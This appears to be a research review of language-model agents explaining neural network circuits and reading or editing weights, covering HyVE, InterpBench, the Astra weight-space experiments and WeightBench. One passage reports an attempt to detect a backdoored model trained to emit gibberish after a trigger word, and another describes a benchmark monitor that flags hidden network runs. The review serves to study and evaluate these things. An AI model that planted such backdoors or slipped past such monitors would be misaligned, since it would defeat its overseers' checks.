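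The most serious problem is that the language model may have memorized the answer. When the team asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss during the analysis because its output never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still contained mistakes. For the box-tracking task, Claude showed no direct recall but guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

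To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, the team mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

At α = 0 the results are intact, and at α = 1 they are fully shuffled. For both systems, accuracy on IOI changed little at the lower noise levels but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. The fall shows that memory alone cannot explain the scores, because noise would make little difference if Claude were only reciting the paper. The steady accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may still have been able to detect the pattern in the noisy results.

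### Exchanging components with the same role

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (the query and key matrices, KQ) and another that determines what it writes (the value and output matrices, OV). The test exchanges each set separately and defines the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

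dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version of KL divergence. Here it measures how much the exchange changes the next-token probabilities. The team averaged the results over 40 prompts.

Each head's silhouette score is then calculated from these distances, the measure Arora and colleagues used for ADAG's groups of neurons. If a head's average distance is 0.2 to its own group and 0.5 to the nearest other group, its score is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average score for each way of grouping the heads.

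| Task | Random groups | Human groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems' groups scored higher than random groups on every task, but usually well below the human groups. Scores also varied considerably between runs. On the acronym task, the agent averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, higher than the human groups. The test could therefore help a user choose between runs. On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the human ones. On the fifth, IOI in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.03).

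The test checks the grouping but not the explanation. If the agent grouped the name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors, it would get the same score as with a correct description. A grouping the model had memorized from a paper would also score well. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable even if they do different things, because swapping them changes little. The test covers only attention heads. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that solves some of the problems they found.

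### Circuits the agent cannot look up in memory

Memorization matters less if the circuits are unfamiliar. For this reason, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 of the InterpBench models in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, leaving out the IOI models. The circuits in these 84 models come from short RASP programs that specify what each part does, so the team could write an answer key for all 163 components (120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads). Each answer has a short description and one of five general roles: indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner. In the program that computes the share of "x" tokens so far, the MLP that marks each "x" is an indicator, and the head that averages the marks is an aggregator.

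Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examines one component at a time:

1. It plans an observation, writes Python code to inspect the component's activations or attention, runs the code and summarizes the result.
2. It proposes one hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It plans an intervention, such as ablation or patching, and states in advance which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it.
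4. It runs the test. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent returns to step 2 with that hypothesis ruled out.

HyVE sees the list of five roles only after it has finished testing, so the list cannot steer its hypotheses. It then assigns a role to each component and infers the task that the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
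|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Two language models judged the descriptions, and the team used the lower of their scores. On a sample of 17 components, these scores agreed well with human judges' scores. The figures for general roles are less impressive given that 72 of the 163 components are mappers, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model averaged only 0.59 on a scale where a partly correct description earns 0.5.

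The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when a test covered only part of the hypothesis, the code failed, or the agent stopped without settling the question. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but almost half of its code runs failed. The circuits average only about two components each, so the results do not show how well an agent would handle the hundreds of nodes in a typical attribution graph.

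The team also tested the agents on a more realistic case, a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Claude explained 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. Both found the main route by which the numbers reach the final position, and Claude also explained components that turned out to be redundant. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might already have known something about the circuit because it is published.

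### Rerunning the experiments behind an explanation

HyVE's code score measures whether a program runs, not whether its result supports the agent's conclusion. Khan and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues, who use agents to check interpretability findings against the underlying code, data and evidence. This lets evaluators grade the research itself instead of how convincing the write-up is. If an agent reports that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 40%, a checker can rerun the ablation and compare the results, and read the code to confirm that the program ablated the right head.

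Such a check would address the second problem that Haklay and colleagues raise, because two agents that gave the same answer could receive different scores if only one had evidence for it. But a rerun alone would not catch a badly chosen experiment, because code that tests the wrong thing gives the same misleading result every time. Khan and colleagues also cite Bissell and colleagues, who used agents for open-ended interpretability experiments and drew practical lessons about the workflow. They did not study how well agents explain circuits.

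### Reading a network from its weights

The agents above mostly study a network by running it. In weight-space programming, a language model works directly on the weights, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read small networks, write new ones and repair faulty ones.

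*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra identified the game a small network had learned to play, the shape an image generator drew and the language a tiny transformer was trained on. Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or prone to flattering the user, but it could once it was able to inspect their attention patterns.

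One of the experiments comes close to ordinary circuit analysis. In small language models that predict one character at a time, Astra multiplied weight matrices to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. This is an established interpretability method that Takehi and colleagues had not mentioned to it. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites an objection by Matthew Honnibal that the post combines very different conditions. Astra worked from raw weights alone in only three experiments, and it also had a Python environment in every experiment on a language model.

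Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the main experiments in three days. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so they were using the weights, but most of the information came from the networks' first layer. Each weight in that layer belongs to a known square of a 10 × 10 board and a known type of object, such as the player or an obstacle. Squares where an object never appears keep their small starting weights, so a person can see roughly where everything is from a simple heatmap of the weights.

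The team then trained networks on three games of its own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it said the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship. Astra located the target on the bottom row but called the game Frogger every time and missed that the ship fires the bullets. In the third game, Astra worked out in only one of three runs that "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra was good at finding where things are but much less reliable at working out what the network's actions do.

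Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a sabotaged language model by reading its weights as text, without running any code. They had trained models with 190 million parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Given a clean and a sabotaged model, Astra picked the sabotaged one in 10 of 10 runs when the bad examples appeared throughout training. When they appeared only at the end, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, and guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. It never found the trigger. In the runs with bad examples throughout training, it relied on a few rare tokens that looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish.

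### Networks that Astra wrote itself

Astra did much better at explaining networks that a language model had written. When asked for a network that plays the game Breakout, it wrote one in a single reply, without running any code. In the replication, its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT post. The team also made mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. Astra's network for the standard game scored almost nothing on these versions, but the new networks it wrote for them averaged 515. This rules out simple recall of a known network.

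These networks resemble the compiled models from Tracr more than trained ones. In the Breakout network from the MIT post, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of the units act as on-off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into ordinary Python code without running the network. The models could use software to analyse the weights. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs also agreed on the mechanism, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

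Each program predicts everything the network does in the game, which is strong evidence of understanding. But the network had a short program behind it. On handwritten digits, where no such program is available, Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives about 97%. The networks people want to interpret are usually trained, and success at reading written networks may not carry over to them.

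### Local arithmetic and familiar datasets

Ahmed examined how far a language model can trace a trained network. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers (about 125,000 parameters each) as text. He gave it no tools and did not name the dataset or its classes.

Claude was good at calculations that involve a few numbers in one place. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It inferred this from a running average that PyTorch starts at 1 by default. Each update keeps 90% of the old value, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains after three. Claude also found that the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, separates its ten outputs into vehicles and animals.

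Ahmed changed the order of the outputs to find out where the class names came from. Claude still found the vehicle group at its new positions, but every pair of classes it named was wrong because it assumed the usual order. It also mistook all three networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks, and described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as one for animal photos. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with its knowledge of familiar datasets, and found no sign that it traced the computation through the middle layers.

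The study does not refute the MIT results, as Ahmed himself stresses. It covers one model other than Astra, mostly with a single run per test, and does not include editing. But it shows another form of the memorization problem found in circuit analysis. Claude correctly answered "CIFAR-10" for some networks, but it gave the same answer for the fast-food networks, so it could have reached the correct answers without understanding the weights.

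### WeightBench

A model that can run a network as often as it likes may find a good edit by trial and error. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, designed a benchmark of 42 tasks that limits this. The agent works in a closed environment that counts every permitted run of the network and watches for hidden ones. The score combines four quantities:

S = G · e^(−2.23 D) · (1 − 0.1 u) · (1 − 0.1 c)

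G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the damage to other abilities, and u and c are the shares of the edit and computation allowances used. If an edit achieves 80% of the possible improvement, lowers another benchmark by 10 percentage points and uses half of each allowance, then S = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
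|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing a network from zero | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

The better models could read small networks and write working ones. They did worse at repairs, and on language models no agent's fix came close to one found with gradients. GPT-6.1-sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score is not directly comparable with the others. The benchmark gives zero to any run its monitor flags until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed these runs yet, so all the scores are lower bounds. Astra was not tested.

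Some of the repair and compression tasks may not be solvable by analyzing the weights alone. For 21 of the 42 tasks, the reference solution uses only the access the agent is allowed. The other reference solutions use extra access, such as gradients, so they prove that a solution exists but not that an agent could find it by analysis.

### Whether a successful edit shows understanding

In the best-known result from the MIT post, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra had Python access to the weights and could study the model's answers to maths problems. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) that Astra traced the repetition to a direction in layers 15 and 19 and adjusted it. The edit changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or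 0.016%.

| Result | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The edit may have let Qwen finish solutions it could already find, and it probably did not teach the model any mathematics. The share of answers that ended before the limit rose by about 60 percentage points, more than the 40-point rise in accuracy. Gemma 3 270M rarely got stuck in loops, and Astra's attempt on it brought no significant improvement. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other text-generation settings.

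The result is good evidence that the edited weights affect looping, but much weaker evidence that Astra understood how the loops arise. As Ahmed points out, a model can find a useful edit by search. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours, which would have left time for many attempts. The two outlets also disagree on whether Astra checked its ideas on training problems or on problems from the tests. If it used test problems, some of the improvement could come from tuning to them.

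Limiting the number of attempts makes search less effective. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares weight edits with prompting and gradient-based training on six tasks. The editing model gets no gradients and at most fifty runs of the network. Even then, a good score measures only what the edited model does, and a different explanation could have led to the same edit. A related problem appeared in the CircuitKIT experiments, where training randomly chosen components improved accuracy about as much as training those in the circuit.

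An explanation of the loops should predict which prompts cause them as well as the benchmark score, and changing another direction in the same layers by the same amount should not stop them. The explanation should also show when an edit cannot help. Qwen apparently had a skill that looping blocked, while Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to remove. WeightBench mixes impossible edits with difficult ones to test whether models can tell them apart, and the Claude models scored about as well as random guessing.
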